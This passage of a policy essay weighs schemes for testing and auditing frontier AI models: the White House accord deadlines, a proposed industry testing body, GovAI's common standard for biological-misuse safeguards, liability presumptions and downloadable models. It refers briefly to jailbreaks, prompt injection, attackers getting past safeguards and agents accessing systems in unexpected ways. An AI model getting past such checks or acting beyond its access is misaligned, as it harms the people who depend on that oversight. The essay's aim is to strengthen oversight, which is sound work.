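The industry might set up its own testing body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. By mid-September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including some Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have good reason to look for flaws, but also to exaggerate them.

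The nearest deadlines come from the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. On 3 December the White House announced dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
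| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

As of 6 December the pledges were still voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

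The external audits may do little to test whether models resist attackers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An agent might do that because someone has attacked it, or it might do so unprompted. Because the minimum standards are internal, each company could write its own.

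### Audits and comparable scores

An audit can check a company's security practices without measuring how well its AI assistant resists attacks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Alder and Birch could both pass an audit that checks whether they attack their own assistants, fix the flaws they find and keep proper records, even if attacks succeeded ten times as often against one assistant as against the other. A buyer would need a common test to discover that difference.

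Audit findings can also stay private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some agreements contain an exit clause that lets a developer block publication of bad findings. The public then learns only that a review took place. The paper cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as a better example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared private information for that report without requiring METR to get their approval before publishing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, because testers work only when a developer invites or pays them.

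A proposal from GovAI, a research organisation, depends on comparable scores. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them. It would have every developer report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers would also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and what the model can do once they succeed.

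They would report separately on each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have strong filters in a public chatbot and weaker ones for approved scientists. The requirements would rise as models became more useful to someone planning an attack. GovAI also sketches overall "safeguard levels" that would show what kind of attacker a product could withstand.

The existing schemes and proposals compare as follows:

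| Scheme | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's common standard | Proposal | Comparable scores from every developer |
| Industry testing body | Under discussion in September 2026 | Common tests, possibly without public scores |
| AIUC-1 | In use | Minimum test scores and an audit; buyers see a certificate |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary | Government review before release |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | An external auditor, internal controls and a board review |
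| Illinois law | Audits begin in 2028 | A yearly audit |

The two schemes with fixed dates, the White House accord and the Illinois law, call for outside audits but not for comparable scores. Of the four channels, only reputation needs public scores. Customers and insurers can ask to see scores privately, although they still need a common test to compare products. Premise 4 is therefore too narrow, because an unpublished score can change what a company ships, and so can an audit if someone has the power to act on it.

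### Objections to required tests

A test may be hard to change once it is written into law. Trout and colleagues warn that a premature standard could lock in checks that have little to do with risk or are easy to game. They estimate that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, will be revised about every five years. They also cite evidence that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling every four months. At that pace, it would double 15 times between revisions.

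Lawmakers can avoid this by stating the goal and letting a named testing body design the test. American electrical codes do this when they require products to be certified by an approved organisation such as UL, which can update its own tests. But this gives a private body considerable power, so the law also needs a way to withdraw approval from that body.

Passing a test could protect a company from legal liability. Under some proposals, governments would license private organisations to verify AI products, and courts would presume that a company whose product had passed took reasonable care. Suppose a company's product passes in January, and the company learns of a serious new attack in March but does nothing. If the pass protects the company completely, people harmed by the attack in April get no compensation, and the company had no legal reason to act.

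The presumption could instead lapse when the company changes the product or learns of a serious flaw. That would make the presumption less attractive, so fewer companies might volunteer for the test. It might also tempt companies to avoid learning about flaws. Trout describes cyber insurers who supplied lawyers to stop investigators from sharing their findings with the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A duty to report incidents would make this harder.

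Large developers may also shape the standard to suit themselves. The companies discussing an industry testing body are among those it would test. They could favour attacks that their own filters already stop, or requirements so expensive that smaller rivals can't meet them. As with antivirus tests, developers should be able to comment on the standard but not control it.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could balance safety against the burden of rules, because insurers have to pay for harm to the public but their customers dislike needless rules. This works only to the extent that the law makes someone liable for that harm. For catastrophic risks, Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that AI companies would own together, as nuclear plant operators own theirs. No single company could control it, but the largest few might still agree on a test they could all pass.

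Downloadable models are harder to regulate, because a rule that makes hosts add filters doesn't affect someone who runs a copy on their own computer. Strict rules for hosts might just lead attackers to use those models instead.

GovAI's idea of scoring each way of offering a model separately would at least show the difference. A downloadable model would get one score by itself and another for each service that runs it behind filters. This solves much of the problem for prompt injection, because a company that runs a downloaded model wants to protect itself, and its customers and insurer can ask for the complete system's score. But someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no customers or insurer to satisfy, and nobody can recall the copies once the weights are out. A jailbreak test can therefore make a difference only before the developer releases them.
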